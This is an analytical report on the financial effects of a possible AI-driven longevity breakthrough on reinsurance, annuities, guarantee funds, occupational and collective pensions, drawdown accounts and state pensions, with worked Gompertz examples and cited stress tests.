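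Insurers pass much of their longevity risk to reinsurers, often through longevity swaps like those pension schemes buy. The market is still growing. Willard (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Swiss Re enters its largest longevity transaction to date*, that Swiss Re had agreed to cover €6 billion of pension liabilities for the Dutch insurer a.s.r. If a breakthrough raised the value of those pensions by 32% and Swiss Re had taken on the whole risk, it would owe about €1.9 billion more than it expected. Smaller buyers are also entering the market. In July, WTW launched a simplified swap for British pension schemes with less than £1 billion (Willard, 2026, *WTW launches streamlined longevity swap solution for sub-£1bn UK pension schemes*).

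In the 2022 stress test, reinsurance reduced the estimated effect of the longevity shock on insurers' capital ratios from about 30 percentage points to about 13. Gerken calls the insurers' exposure to reinsurers well diversified, since the largest reinsurer accounted for only 15% of the expected longevity claims. Nearly 70% of the exposure was to reinsurers in Bermuda, the United States, Germany, Ireland and Canada.

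Spreading the risk over many reinsurers protects an insurer if one of them fails because of bad investments or poor management. It helps much less when people live longer everywhere, since all the reinsurers lose money at once. Faragher and Coughlan warn that a shock of this size could make the protection "effectively worthless". Companies with little business besides longevity risk would be the most vulnerable. Guy Carpenter's *Longevity risk* (2015) notes that virtually all the companies that bought life policies from AIDS patients eventually closed.

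The parties to a swap usually guard against default with collateral, assets that one side sets aside for the other. Suppose a reinsurer uses a swap to take on the longevity risk of an annuity paying 20,000 a year. At the start, the fixed payments it will receive and the annuity payments it will make are each worth about 288,000, ignoring its fee. A breakthrough then raises the value of the annuity payments to 381,000. If collateral is based on the new forecast, the reinsurer must set aside another 93,000 at once, although it would not pay most of that sum for more than twenty years.

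Collateral for longevity swaps is cheap in normal times. *Counterparty risk collateralization of longevity swaps* puts its cost at about the same level as in the interest-rate swap market, and often much lower. In a breakthrough, however, every insurer and pension scheme with a swap would ask for more collateral at the same time. Reinsurers might have to sell assets at low prices to provide it, or might fail even though they could still make their yearly payments. Tying collateral to actual deaths instead would give reinsurers more time, but buyers would depend on an unsecured promise for longer.

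Funded reinsurance leaves the insurer more exposed to the reinsurer, because it transfers the investments as well as the longevity risk. As Hymans Robertson's *Under pressure* explains, the insurer pays a premium upfront and the reinsurer sends it the annuity payments each month. If the reinsurer gets into financial trouble, the insurer can take over the collateral and use it to pay the annuities itself.

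In its 2025 stress test, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked insurers what would happen if, after a market crash, each lost the funded reinsurer whose failure would hurt it most. The insurers would take back £12.3 billion of liabilities, about half of everything they had reinsured this way, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 154% to 144%. The regulator considers this manageable for now but is concerned about the rapid growth of funded reinsurance, collateral that is hard to sell, and reinsurers that all depend on similar investments.

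But as LCP points out, the 2025 test had no longevity stress. If a breakthrough caused the reinsurers to fail, the insurers would have to take the annuities back at a higher cost, while the collateral might be no larger. A 32% increase on £12.3 billion would leave a gap of £3.9 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority intends to launch its next life insurance test in January 2028. Even if that test includes longer lives, it will come six years after the last one that did.

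Pacific Life Re, which sells reinsurance, argues that funded deals increase the total capital behind annuities. If the reinsurer's capital model is similar to the insurer's, it must hold roughly what the insurer would have held, and the insurer keeps some capital as well. The argument is sound on that assumption but weaker for a reinsurer whose home regulator requires less capital. Either way, the added capital would have to be several times today's requirement for longevity risk to absorb the losses from a breakthrough.

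### Selling the risk to investors

Global bond and share markets are far larger than the reinsurance industry, so a loss that would ruin a reinsurer might be small for investors as a whole. A longevity bond would let them share that loss. Investors hand over money at the start, and if people live longer, the issuer pays the investors less or pays the insurer more. Because the investors have already paid in, the insurer doesn't depend on their ability to pay later.

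The best-known attempt was a 25-year bond that the European Investment Bank and BNP Paribas announced in 2004, whose payments would depend on how many English and Welsh men born in 1938 were still alive. They withdrew it in late 2005 for lack of buyers. It would also have ended too soon for an insurer with 65-year-old customers, because in the Gompertz example just over half of the added cost of a breakthrough comes after the twenty-fifth year.

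A longer bond would solve that problem, but investors can lose only what they have put in, so the bond stops protecting the insurer once that money runs out. The insurer also bears the risk that its customers' lifespans differ from those of the population the bond tracks, and the gap could be wide if wealthier people received new treatments first. Governments could issue longevity bonds too, but taxpayers would then bear the loss.

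### Insolvent on paper, with cash in hand

In the table above, a breakthrough leaves the example insurer with a shortfall of 47 million. But in the first ten years it would pay out only about 4.5 million more than planned, an increase of just over 2%. Its 323 million of assets, earning 3% a year, would cover every payment for more than 26 years. Annuitants generally can't cash in their contracts, so they couldn't start a run as bank depositors can.

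Regulators would have time to see whether a life-extending treatment worked outside trials and how many people took it, which is the best reason to think that a longevity shock need not become a financial crisis. If AI raised interest rates, the higher rates might also cover part of insurers' shortfall.

An insurer that delays cuts and keeps paying in full uses up money that its longest-lived customers will need. The example insurer could make its money last by immediately cutting all its annuities by 13%. After ten years of full payments, the necessary cut would be 23%, and after twenty years it would be 50%. If nobody acted, the money would run out when the customers were about 91, with more than 60% of them still alive.

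Under European law, an insurer would run out of time to restore its capital before it ran out of cash. An insurer that falls below its capital requirement must submit a recovery plan within two months and restore its capital within six, though its supervisor can allow three more. If it falls below a lower minimum, it has three months to recover before it loses its licence. Supervisors can extend the six-month deadline by up to seven years when an exceptional situation affects much of the market. The situations named in the law are market crashes, long periods of low interest rates and high-impact catastrophes. A medical breakthrough does not clearly fit any of these, so supervisors might need a change in the law to grant the longer extension.

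Regulators have let insurers spread a jump in reserves over many years before. When Solvency II took effect in 2016, it raised the reserves insurers needed for some existing business, and regulators let them phase in the increase until 2032. At the end of 2021, this relief still made up 22% of the British insurers' eligible capital. A similar measure after a breakthrough would prevent healthy insurers from having to raise money all at once. But it would also make insolvent insurers look solvent, and unless regulators stopped dividends, shareholders could withdraw money annuitants would need later.

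British rules let annuity insurers ignore some falls in the market price of their bonds, on the grounds that an insurer that holds a bond until it matures will still receive the promised payments. That reasoning does not apply to longer lives, because if customers live ten years longer, the insurer will have to make the extra payments.

Regulators could also stop an insurer from taking new customers, or move its annuities to a stronger company if one remained. A 2023 British law lets a court reduce what a failing insurer owes instead of closing it, and new EU rules will give authorities similar powers from January 2027. Using these powers early could spread a modest cut over all annuitants, but regulators would find that hard to justify while the insurer was still paying everyone on time and the breakthrough might still extend lives less than expected.

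Requiring insurers to hold enough capital in advance would avoid these choices but make annuities expensive. Suppose they had to hold capital worth 32% of their reserves, and shareholders wanted a return 6 percentage points above what the assets earned. The extra return would cost 1.9% of the reserves each year, almost two-thirds of the interest the reserves would earn at 3%. Even with less demanding assumptions, *Systematic longevity risk* (2020) finds that an annuity provider cannot adequately reward its shareholders for bearing the risk that everyone lives longer. It also finds that retirees would rather share that risk among themselves than pay an insurer to take it.

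### What guarantee funds could cover

If an insurer fails, a guarantee fund may pay its customers. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme covers annuities in full. In most US states, a guaranty association covers annuity benefits with a present value of up to $250,000. The EU has no common scheme, and the Netherlands, where insurers are taking over more pensions, has none for life insurance.

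The American limit would cover a smaller share of each annuity if people lived longer. In the Gompertz example, an annuity of $20,000 a year bought at 65 has a present value of $288,000, so the limit covers 87% of it. If the association used the same discount rate and the new forecast after a breakthrough, the present value would rise to $381,000 and the limit would cover 66%.

Paying for the cover is the harder problem, because these guarantee funds hold little money in advance and collect most of it from surviving insurers after a failure. American associations can typically charge each insurer no more than 2% of its premiums a year, and Britain's scheme can raise less than £1 billion a year from life insurers. Those levies are enough to spread the cost of one failed company over the rest of the industry. After a longevity breakthrough, though, the surviving insurers would also be short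 of capital, and a large levy could push more of them into insolvency. The funds could borrow and repay over decades, which would suit losses that emerge slowly, but only a government could lend on that scale.

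## Who pays in employer schemes, collective pensions and individual accounts

The employer pays for longer lives in a defined benefit scheme, the members pay in a collective pension, and the owner pays in a defined contribution account. But an employer can go bankrupt and leave pensioners with less, and many account owners spend so little of their savings that they could afford to live much longer than they expect.

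### A fully funded scheme after each scenario

Suppose a scheme holds £500 million in assets, equal to the value of the pensions it owes. Pensioners aged 65 account for 60% of that value, close to pensioners' 59% share across British schemes. The rest is owed to members aged 45, whose pensions start at 65. The pensions do not rise with prices, and the discount rate is 3%.

| Scenario | Rise in liabilities | Deficit | Funding ratio | Yearly payment to clear the deficit in ten years |
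|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gain | 4% | £20 million | 96% | £2.3 million |
| Fast gain | 17% | £86 million | 85% | £10 million |
| Breakthrough | 33% | £164 million | 75% | £19 million |

The fast gain costs this scheme more than it would cost an insurer with only pensioners, because the gain adds 28% to the value of the 45-year-olds' pensions. But the employer has more time than an insurer, because it does not have to hold capital against longer lives, and British and American law let it repair a deficit over several years. A company with a yearly profit of £40 million would give up about 6% of it after the slow gain, a quarter after the fast gain and nearly half after the breakthrough.

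Employers have faced an increase of roughly this size before, but much more slowly. Agarwal, Ewald and Wang (2020), in *Sharing of longevity basis risk in pension schemes with income-drawdown guarantees*, cite an estimate that longer lifespans alone raised the wealth a defined benefit scheme needed by 29% between 1970 and 2007. The breakthrough would require a similar increase within a decade.

British schemes have a cushion, but its size depends on which benefits are counted and how they are priced. The schemes' combined funding ratio was 122.2% in March 2026, down from 125.0% a year earlier, according to Financial News' *PPF funding ratio for UK DB schemes falls 2.8 points to 122.2%* (2026). That ratio counts only the reduced benefits that the Pension Protection Fund would pay if employers failed, and it would fall to 92% if liabilities rose by 33%, as in the example. The Pension Protection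 Fund estimated that in March 2025 the ratio was only 95.8% for full pensions at the prices insurers would charge, with 3,207 of 4,838 schemes in deficit. The same rise in liabilities would reduce that ratio to 72%.

Schemes' surpluses may also shrink. In a survey by the insurer L&G (2026), 57% of schemes were considering taking money out of their surplus, for instance to improve benefits or pay the employer. LCP warns that the amount a scheme can release depends critically on its lifespan assumptions. A scheme that has paid out its surplus will need new money from the employer if its members then live longer than expected.

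In a survey of trustees, the people who run these schemes, 88% had not yet decided how new health innovations could affect their liabilities, and 69% had not considered weight-loss drugs. Standard Life, which published the survey in June 2026, sells insurance against the risk that medical progress raises those liabilities. The survey took place in August 2025 and covered only 100 trustees, all from schemes with more than £100 million.

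Ignoring weight-loss drugs matters little, since on the reinsurer RGA's central estimate they would add well under 1% to the cost of a British pension. Having no view on medical advances at all is more serious, because the scenarios above differ by a factor of eight. Even the Pension Protection Fund's chief actuary makes no explicit allowance for new drugs and treatments, on the grounds that their effects will take time to understand.

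### When the employer fails

About 0.31% of employers sponsoring British pension schemes became insolvent in the year to March 2025, according to the Pension Protection Fund. At that rate, roughly one in eleven would fail over thirty years. Large pension deficits would raise the rate, especially among companies whose schemes are large compared with their profits.

When an employer fails and its scheme can't afford the Fund's level of compensation, the Fund takes over the scheme's assets and pensions. People who have already reached the scheme's pension age keep their full starting pension, while younger members generally get 90%. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, one court ruling removed the cap on compensation because it discriminated by age, and another guaranteed every member at least half of their original pension. Yearly increases cannot exceed 2.5%, so a member who lives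 much longer than expected could lose a lot of purchasing power.

The Fund had £15.1 billion more than it needed for existing claims in March 2026. It describes this money as a reserve against future insolvencies, bad markets and longer lives. A new law grants increases on some pensions earned before April 1997, which will use about £1.4 billion of the reserve and leave £13.7 billion.

That is enough to cover a breakthrough for the people the Fund already pays. Its annual report estimates that one extra year of life would raise its liabilities from £17.5 billion to £18.2 billion. Ten times that increase is about £6.5 billion, less than half the remaining reserve.

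The other £7 billion would have to cover schemes whose employers failed later. Suppose a breakthrough left schemes £100 billion short of the Fund's level of compensation. If 0.31% of that shortfall reached the Fund each year, the £7 billion would last more than twenty years. If a recession or the deficits raised the figure to 3%, the money would last less than three years. The Fund's safety therefore depends more on how many employers fail together than on how long its present members live.

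The Fund has charged ordinary schemes no levy since 2025, but it could start again. It would then be collecting from employers already struggling with their own deficits. If the levy didn't raise enough, the government could reduce compensation under British law.

The American equivalent, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, had a surplus of about $54 billion in its programme for single-employer schemes in September 2024. For someone whose pension starts at 65 in a scheme that fails in 2026, it guarantees up to $93,477 a year, with no increases for inflation. Private American schemes hold $3.0 trillion. If they were fully funded and their liabilities rose by 33%, they would be about $1 trillion short. The Corporation would owe only the part left by failed employers, but its surplus is about a twentieth of the full $1 trillion, and under federal law the government is not liable for the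 Corporation's debts.

The Corporation does not cover state and local government schemes, which hold much of America's defined benefit money. Taxpayers back those schemes. A 33% rise in liabilities would cut the average funding ratio across American public and private schemes from 74.5% to 56%.

In the IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin*, Faragher and Coughlan write that an extreme shock would probably raise defined benefit liabilities to "unserviceable" levels. This claim seems too strong for British private schemes as a group, because they have large assets and would not have to pay most of the extra pensions for decades. It is more plausible for a weak company with a large scheme, or for an American city that already struggles to pay its contributions.

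### How a collective pension adjusts

The simplest collective pension is a pool of retirees of the same age with equal shares. Each year the fund pays everyone an income, invests what is left, and divides the result among those still alive:

$$Y(t+1) = \frac{\left(Y(t)-B(t)\right)(1+R)}{s}$$

Here *Y* is the money in the fund per living member, *B* the income paid to each member at the start of the year, *R* the investment return and *s* the share of members who survive the year. If more members survive than expected, *s* is higher and there is less money in the fund for each survivor.

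Agarwal and colleagues use a more general version in which the fund's manager takes a fraction of the money left by members who die. In the case they solve, the manager takes all of it, so survivors gain nothing from other members' deaths. The formula above sets that fraction to zero, as a fund run only for its members would.

The fund then divides *Y* by the annuity factor for the members' new age to find the next income. Substituting the first formula into that step gives the adjustment rule:

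$$B(t+1) = B(t) \times \frac{1+R}{1+r} \times \frac{p}{s} \times \frac{a_{\text{old}}}{a_{\text{new}}}$$

The first fraction compares the actual return with *r*, the return the fund assumed. The second compares *p*, the share of members the fund expected to survive the year, with the share who did. The third compares the annuity factor under the old lifespan forecast with the factor under the new one. If returns and deaths match the fund's assumptions and the lifespan forecast doesn't change, every fraction equals 1 and the income stays the same.

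In the Gompertz example, the fund expects 925 of every 1,000 members aged 85 to survive the year. If death rates have fallen by 69%, about 976 survive. The second fraction is then 0.95, and everyone's income drops by 5%.

The third fraction can change income much faster. A breakthrough raises the annuity factor at 65 by 32%, so a fund that recognises it at once can pay only 1/1.32, or 76%, of the old income, a cut of about 24%. The slow gain would require a cut of 3–4%, and the fast gain a cut of 9%.

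A fund could also keep its old forecast and adjust only for the deaths it observes. The table shows a pension of 20,000 a year under both policies, assuming death rates fall by 69% when the members are 65.

| Age | Income if the fund changes its forecast at once | Income if it adjusts only for actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15,200 | 20,000 |
| 75 | 15,200 | 17,800 |
| 85 | 15,200 | 12,900 |
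| 95 | 15,200 | 5,300 |

Both columns have the same value at 65. Waiting protects income for the first decade, but the members who live longest then lose nearly three-quarters of their income, at an age when they can do little about it. A collective pension therefore needs a good forecast as much as an insurer does. A bad forecast won't bankrupt the pension, but will cause it to overpay members in their seventies and underpay those in their nineties.

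### Collective plans in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands

In Royal Mail's collective pension plan, the company and its employees pay fixed shares of wages, and the company does not have to add money if members live longer. Each year the plan's actuary calculates the rate of future increases that the assets can support, and that rate applies to workers and pensioners alike. The plan cuts pensions only if the assets cannot support them even with no increases. Since July 2026, British law has also allowed unrelated employers to share a plan of this kind.

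A plan can absorb a large shock by raising pensions more slowly. Suppose it earns 3% a year and intends to raise a 65-year-old's pension by 2% a year. To balance its books in the Gompertz example, it would have to lower the increase to 1.6% after the slow gain and 1.0% after the fast gain. After a breakthrough, it would have to reduce the pension by 0.5% a year. The member would see no sudden drop, but by 85 the pension would be 39% lower than the plan had intended. Younger members would lose more because they have more years of increases to come.

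Canada's variable payment life annuities work more like the simple pool. Retirees move savings from a workplace defined contribution plan into a shared fund, which pays them for life and adjusts their payments for investment returns and deaths among members. The University of British Columbia's faculty plan has offered one since 1967, but federal tax law let other workplace plans offer them only in 2021, and few have done so. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries made these annuities one of its priorities for 2026, according to Benefits Canada's *Rising life expectancy increasing liabilities, service costs for pension plan sponsors* (2026).

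The Institute's new life tables add 2–3% to the cost of pensions, and who pays depends on the type of plan. In a defined benefit plan, the employer pays the increase. A variable annuity fund that had used the old tables would have to cut retirees' incomes by about the same percentage, unless good investment returns made up for it.

By 1 January 2028, most Dutch workplace pensions must move to contracts that give each member a personal share of the fund's assets instead of a promised pension. The fund then recalculates retirees' incomes every year. The old promises were never complete guarantees, because funds cut pensions or withheld increases when they were short of money. PFZW, the large fund for health and care workers, switched at the start of 2026, and ABP, the larger fund for government and education, planned to follow in January 2027.

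The main Dutch contract includes a shared reserve of up to 15% of the fund's assets, which can soften cuts. If the reserve were full and the fund used all of it after a breakthrough, the cut would be 11% instead of 24%. But that would leave nothing for the next shock, and younger members who had helped build the reserve would have paid for part of older members' longer retirements.

### Retirees who are already drawing down

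Australia is a good place to see how people manage without a guaranteed income. Employers must pay 12% of wages into each worker's retirement account, and retirees don't have to turn the money into an annuity. In the IFoA's bulletin, the consultant Philip Clark calculates what a 67-year-old man can spend each year from A$100,000 if the money earns 5% a year.

| Choice at 67 | Yearly income | Chance of outliving the money |
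|---|---|---|
| Spend faster | $8,750 | 50% |
| Spend cautiously | $6,650 | 10% |
| Buy an annuity | $7,330 | Only if the insurer fails |

The cautious retiree's money lasts until about 95. If a breakthrough cut death rates by 69%, his chance of living past that age would rise from 10% to 49%. To return the risk of outliving his money to 10%, he would have to make it last until about 107 by cutting his spending by 12%, to roughly $5,800 a year. If he found out only at 85, he would have about $53,600 left and would need to cut his spending by 39%. Early warning therefore matters a lot to people with individual accounts, who have no actuary to revise the forecast for them.

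Most Australians spend less than even the cautious plan allows at first. According to government figures cited by Clark, 60–65% of account holders withdraw only the legal minimum, which is 5% of the balance between ages 65 and 74 and rises in steps to 14% from age 95. Clark attributes this to a fear of running out, though some people may treat the official minimum as advice. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, estimates that up to 65% of savings drawn down this way will remain unspent when their owners die.

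From a pension policy standpoint, taking only the minimum withdrawal wastes retirement savings, but it also leaves a large private reserve against longer lives. A retiree who began with $100,000 at 67, earned 5% a year and always took the minimum would still have about $46,000 at 95. The income would shrink after that but never stop completely, because the minimum is a percentage of whatever is left. If these retirees lived ten years longer, their heirs would bear much of the cost by inheriting less.

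People spend more freely once they have a guaranteed income. Among customers who bought a lifetime income product from the Australian company AMP, the share withdrawing only the minimum from their other savings fell from 44% to 13%. Buyers' total income rose by about 60%, partly because the purchase increased some buyers' means-tested state pension. These figures come from AMP, and the product may not have caused the whole change, because the buyers had chosen it and received advice. An American study by Blanchett and Finke found that retirees may spend up to 80% more when their savings take the form of lifelong income.

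Governments that encourage lifelong incomes face a trade-off. Retirees live better, but they use up the savings that would have protected them if a breakthrough lengthened their lives, and more of the risk of a longer life moves to an insurer or a pool. In Australia the state also takes on some of this risk, because a retiree whose savings are running down can qualify for more of the means-tested Age Pension, which pays a single person up to about $1,144 a fortnight.

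### Whether flexible pensions protect people better

Tapper, a British campaigner for collective pensions, argues that these pensions could withstand a ten-year jump in life expectancy more easily than defined benefit schemes and annuities. A collective plan cannot bankrupt an employer or insurer, and its members do not depend on a compensation fund. He concedes that telling members their pensions were falling would be unpleasant, but suggests they could take comfort in living ten years longer.

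He is right that the plan would survive. In the Gompertz example, its members would collect 76% of the old income for 50% longer, so their total lifetime pension would rise by about 13%. But they have to pay for rent, food and heating out of each year's income, and a 24% cut would be hard for anyone with little other money.

A guarantee can leave pensioners better off even when the company behind it fails. After a breakthrough, the insurer in the previous section could pay its customers for life if it immediately cut their annuities by 13%. A collective fund with the same members and no capital would have to cut pensions by 22%, which is lower than 24% because those members are already 65 and death rates take ten years to fall. The insurer's shareholders absorb the difference between the two cuts, and a compensation scheme might cover the remaining 13%. Pensioners in a defined benefit scheme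 with a healthy employer would lose nothing.

However, annuity buyers pay for the capital behind insurers' guarantees whether or not a breakthrough comes, and employers found open-ended promises so expensive that most have closed their schemes to new members. For many workers, the realistic alternative to a collective pension is a personal account, which leaves them to manage both systematic longevity risk and the individual risk that a collective pension would remove.

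Flexibility also helps when a lifespan forecast proves too high. Annuity buyers who overpay get no refund, but a collective fund that had cut incomes because of a promising drug could raise them again if the drug proved less effective than expected. Members who died before the increase would have had their incomes cut unnecessarily.

The hardest case for a collective pension is a treatment that reaches only some of its members. The fund would cut everyone's income because the average member was living longer. Members who could not afford the drug, or did not respond to it, would take the same 24% cut without living any longer.

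## What longer lives cost state pensions, and how automatic rules respond

In a pay-as-you-go state pension, longer lives raise costs only as they add pensioners. The increase builds slowly but eventually becomes proportionally larger than in most funded schemes. Several countries have laws that raise the pension age or lower pensions by formula as life expectancy rises. These laws can recover much of the cost of a gradual gain in lifespan, but most would act decades too late after a breakthrough. Governments have also suspended or softened them over much smaller changes.

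### The pay-as-you-go balance

Suppose a country has *L* workers who earn an average wage *w* and pay a share *c* of it in contributions. It also has *R* pensioners, who receive an average pension *b*. If the system neither saves nor borrows, contributions equal pensions:

$$c \times w \times L = b \times R$$

Dividing both sides by total wages gives the contribution rate:

$$c = \frac{b}{w} \times \frac{R}{L}$$

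The first fraction is the average pension relative to the average wage. The second is the number of pensioners per worker, which rises when people live longer. The government can then let contributions rise, cut pensions relative to wages, or raise the pension age so that some people who would have been pensioners keep working.

In a country where everyone works from age 20 to 65 and then draws a pension for 20 years, there are 20 pensioners for every 45 workers if births stay constant. A pension worth half the average wage then requires a contribution rate of 22.2%. If retirement lengthens to 30 years, the contribution rate must rise by half, to 33.3%, or pensions must fall by a third. To avoid both, the government must keep the ratio of retirement to work at 20 to 45 over an adult life that now lasts 75 years. That means 51.9 years of work and 23.1 of retirement, so the pension age rises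 by about seven years, to nearly 72.

| Scenario | Years of retirement at 65 | Rise in contributions | Or cut in pensions | Or rise in pension age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gain | 21 | 5% | 5% | 0.7 years |
| Fast gain | 23.4 | 17% | 15% | 2.4 years |
| Breakthrough | 30 | 50% | 33% | 6.9 years |

The figures in the fast-gain row are based on the 3.4 years of life that people now aged 65 would gain. Younger people would gain more, so the figures would rise as those people reach retirement.

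A later pension age works well because it means fewer pensioners and more workers. People in the example would spend about 70% of their extra years working and the rest retired. If the pension age rose by the full ten years, contributions could fall to 18%.

The breakthrough raises the cost of a pay-as-you-go pension by 50%, compared with 32% for a level funded pension at a 3% discount rate, because a pay-as-you-go system earns no interest towards its most distant payments.

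### The Brookings simulation

Harris and colleagues estimated the budget cost for the United States, where Social Security pays the state pension and Medicare provides health insurance to people over 65. They started from the official assumption that every death rate falls by 0.74% a year and raised that decline to 2% or 3%. Then they calculated how much larger the older population would be, what its benefits would cost, and the interest on any extra debt. In three of their four scenarios, AI also changes how fast Medicare spending per person grows, by changing how much care people use and its price.

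| Scenario | Yearly fall in death rates | Growth in use of care | Growth in prices | Change in 2034 deficit (% of GDP) | Change in 2044 deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | As forecast | As forecast | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5 points slower | 0.5 points slower | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3% | 1 point slower | 1 point slower | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 3% | 1 point faster | 1 point slower | +0.4 | +1.6 |

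To two decimal places, the 2044 results run from an increase of 1.63% of GDP to a decrease of 0.82%, which would reduce that year's deficit by about a ninth. (The written description of scenario 2 has use and prices growing faster, but the simulation slows both, and the results fit the simulation.)

Most of this range comes from health care. Scenarios 3 and 4 have the same death rates and prices and differ only in whether people use more or less care, which changes the 2044 deficit by about 2.4% of GDP.

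Scenario 4 is also a good estimate of what the fast gain would cost by itself, because its faster growth in the use of care cancels its slower growth in prices, keeping Medicare spending per person close to the official forecast. The population figures support this estimate. By 2044, 73.2 million Americans would be 65 or over on the official assumption, compared with 78.4 million if death rates fell by 2% a year and 82.4 million if they fell by 3%. The faster decline adds about 1.8 times as many older people as the slower one, and scenario 4 similarly costs about 1.7 times as much as scenario 1.

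Scenario 3 saves money only because Medicare spending per person ends up roughly 30% below forecast. Harris and colleagues call their health assumptions highly speculative and say that even the direction of AI's effect is unknown. They cite a review of earlier research that attributes an average of 35% of past growth in health spending to technological change, partly because it allowed doctors to treat more conditions.

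The simulation leaves out several things that could change the result. It holds productivity and tax bases, including payroll, constant, so it counts no revenue from faster growth. It assumes no extra births or immigration, and that nobody retires later because they expect to live longer. It also omits Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which pays for much of America's nursing home care. And it stops in 2044, when the cost of longer lives is still rising quickly.

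Harris and colleagues cite Japan, where death rates fell by about 6% a year between 1948 and 1958, to show that a 3% decline is possible. But that average gives equal weight to every age from 0 to 100, and Japan was recovering from a war and bringing infectious diseases under control. Japan's experience is therefore weak evidence about how fast death rates could fall after 65.

### What official forecasters test

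The Trustees who oversee Social Security test much smaller changes over a much longer period. In their 2026 report, they measure the programme's shortfall as a percentage of taxable payroll, the wages on which workers and employers pay Social Security tax. In their central forecast, death rates fall by 0.73% a year from 2035 to 2100.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Shortfall over 25 years | Shortfall over 75 years | Shortfall in 2100 alone | Reserves run out |
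|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 2.54% | 3.76% | 4.94% | 2034 |
| 0.73% | 2.69% | 4.42% | 6.57% | 2034 |
| 1.24% | 2.89% | 5.20% | 8.27% | 2034 |

Faster declines in death rates bring in almost no extra revenue. Death rates under 50 are already so low that even a large fall adds few workers. Preventing deaths among people in their fifties adds to payroll, but the extra revenue doesn't cover their later pensions and disability benefits. Lower death rates after 62 add pensioners but hardly any workers.

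The Trustees estimate that each extra 0.1 percentage point of yearly improvement adds about 0.15% of payroll to the 75-year shortfall. If that ratio held for improvement as fast as 3% a year, the fast gain would add about 3.4% of payroll, or 1.2% of GDP, to a shortfall that the Center for Retirement Research (2026) puts at 1.5% of GDP. The true increase is probably larger, because the cost per point rises slightly across the three rows of the table. The 1.2% estimate is lower than the 1.6% from scenario 4 mainly because it excludes Medicare. It is also a 75-year average, while the Brookings figure is for one year.

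A shortfall of 7.8% of payroll would be close to the worst 2.5% of the Trustees' 5,000 random simulations, which vary births, immigration, wages and other factors as well as death rates. The Trustees warn that the true range could be wider, because the simulations reflect only the kinds of change that have already happened.

The central assumption about how fast death rates fall is 0.73% a year, unchanged from the 2025 report, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). New mortality data and updated calculations reduced the projected shortfall by 0.09% of payroll. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, finds the Trustees' mortality and productivity assumptions unpersuasive and argues that they mask the full effect of lower births and immigration. Lowering the births assumption from 1.90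 to 1.75 children per woman added 0.33% of payroll to the shortfall, about as much as 0.2 percentage points of extra mortality improvement would add.

Social Security has no formula that adjusts benefits for longer lives, although an earlier reform is raising the full pension age to 67. Instead, a cruder legal rule bars its trust funds from borrowing, so when the reserves run out, benefits must fall to match income unless Congress acts. The reserves are projected to run out in 2034 under all three assumptions about death rates, so Americans will probably face this decision before anyone knows how AI has affected lifespans.

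The European Commission's *2024 Ageing Report* includes a test in which life expectancy at birth is two years higher than forecast by 2070. Public pensions cost the average EU country 11.4% of GDP, and the report's central projection for 2070 is 11.8%, according to the Finnish Centre for Pensions' *EU's pension expenditure projection up to 2070*. By the pay-as-you-go equation, adding two years to a twenty-year retirement would raise the 2070 figure by a tenth, or about 1.2% of GDP, if governments changed nothing. The Commission's result is smaller because two more years of life expectancy at birth mean less than two more at 65, the gain arrives gradually, and many countries' laws would automatically offset part of the cost. The projection therefore depends on governments letting those laws take effect.

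### How the automatic rules work

Sweden and Finland adjust the pension itself. Each Swedish worker has an individual account that records contributions but holds no money, because the pension agency uses the cash to pay current pensioners. The agency raises the account balance each year in line with average incomes. At retirement, the agency divides the balance by an annuity divisor, which works like the annuity factor in the earlier sections with a discount rate of 1.6%. Pensions then rise 1.6 percentage points less than average incomes each year, because the starting pension already includes that return.

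In the Gompertz example, the divisor at 65 would be 16.7, so a balance of 3 million kronor would pay about 15,000 a month. After a breakthrough, the divisor would rise to 23.3, and the same balance would pay about 10,700 a month, or 28% less.

The cut would arrive gradually, because the agency bases the divisor on death rates from the previous five years, not on a forecast. If death rates fell by 69% over ten years, they would be 44% lower by the fifth year and still falling, but someone retiring that year would get a divisor that reflected a fall of only about a quarter. The divisor stays fixed from about age 65, so that person would be overpaid for life.

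Sweden has a second rule to catch such errors. If the system's liabilities exceed its assets, which include the estimated value of future contributions, a "brake" slows the growth of accounts and pensions until assets and liabilities balance. Current pensioners then share the cost.

Finland multiplies each new pension by a life expectancy coefficient, which compares the cost of a lifelong pension under the death rates of the mid-2000s with its cost under recent ones. So far this has reduced new pensions by about 5%. For people born in 1965 or later, the pension age also rises with life expectancy, by at most two months for each birth year, and the coefficient cuts their pensions by correspondingly less. Under the rules before that change, the breakthrough in the Gompertz example would have lowered the coefficient by about 27%.

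Denmark and the Netherlands adjust the pension age. Under a 2006 agreement, the Danish parliament votes every five years on whether to raise the age in line with life expectancy at 60. The formula aims for an average of about 14.5 years on the state pension. Each rise can be at most one year and takes effect fifteen years after the vote.

The Dutch formula adopted in 2019 raises the pension age by eight months for each year added to life expectancy at 65. That is two-thirds of the gain, close to the seven-tenths that keeps contributions stable in the 45-year example. The government raises the age in three-month steps, each announced five years ahead. At one step a year, it would take 27 years to add the 6.7 years the formula would require after a breakthrough.

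### A breakthrough under the Danish rule

The 45-year example can show how much these delays matter. Suppose death rates after 65 fall by 69% over ten years, and the country has Denmark's rule but a starting pension age of 65. Parliament votes in year 5 for the first one-year rise, which takes effect in year 20, and votes for another one-year rise every five years after that.

| Years since the breakthrough began | Pension age under the rule | Contribution rate under the rule | Contribution rate if the age stays at 65 |
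|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 65 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 66 | 29% | 31% |
| 30 | 68 | 28% | 33% |
| 40 | 70 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 72 | 22% | 33% |

The rule takes half a century to restore the balance. Contributions peak at about 31% just before the first rise, and nearly everyone who works through those decades pays more than the system was designed to charge. With five years' notice instead of fifteen, the rate in year 20 would be 26% instead of 29%, and contributions would return to 22% ten years sooner.

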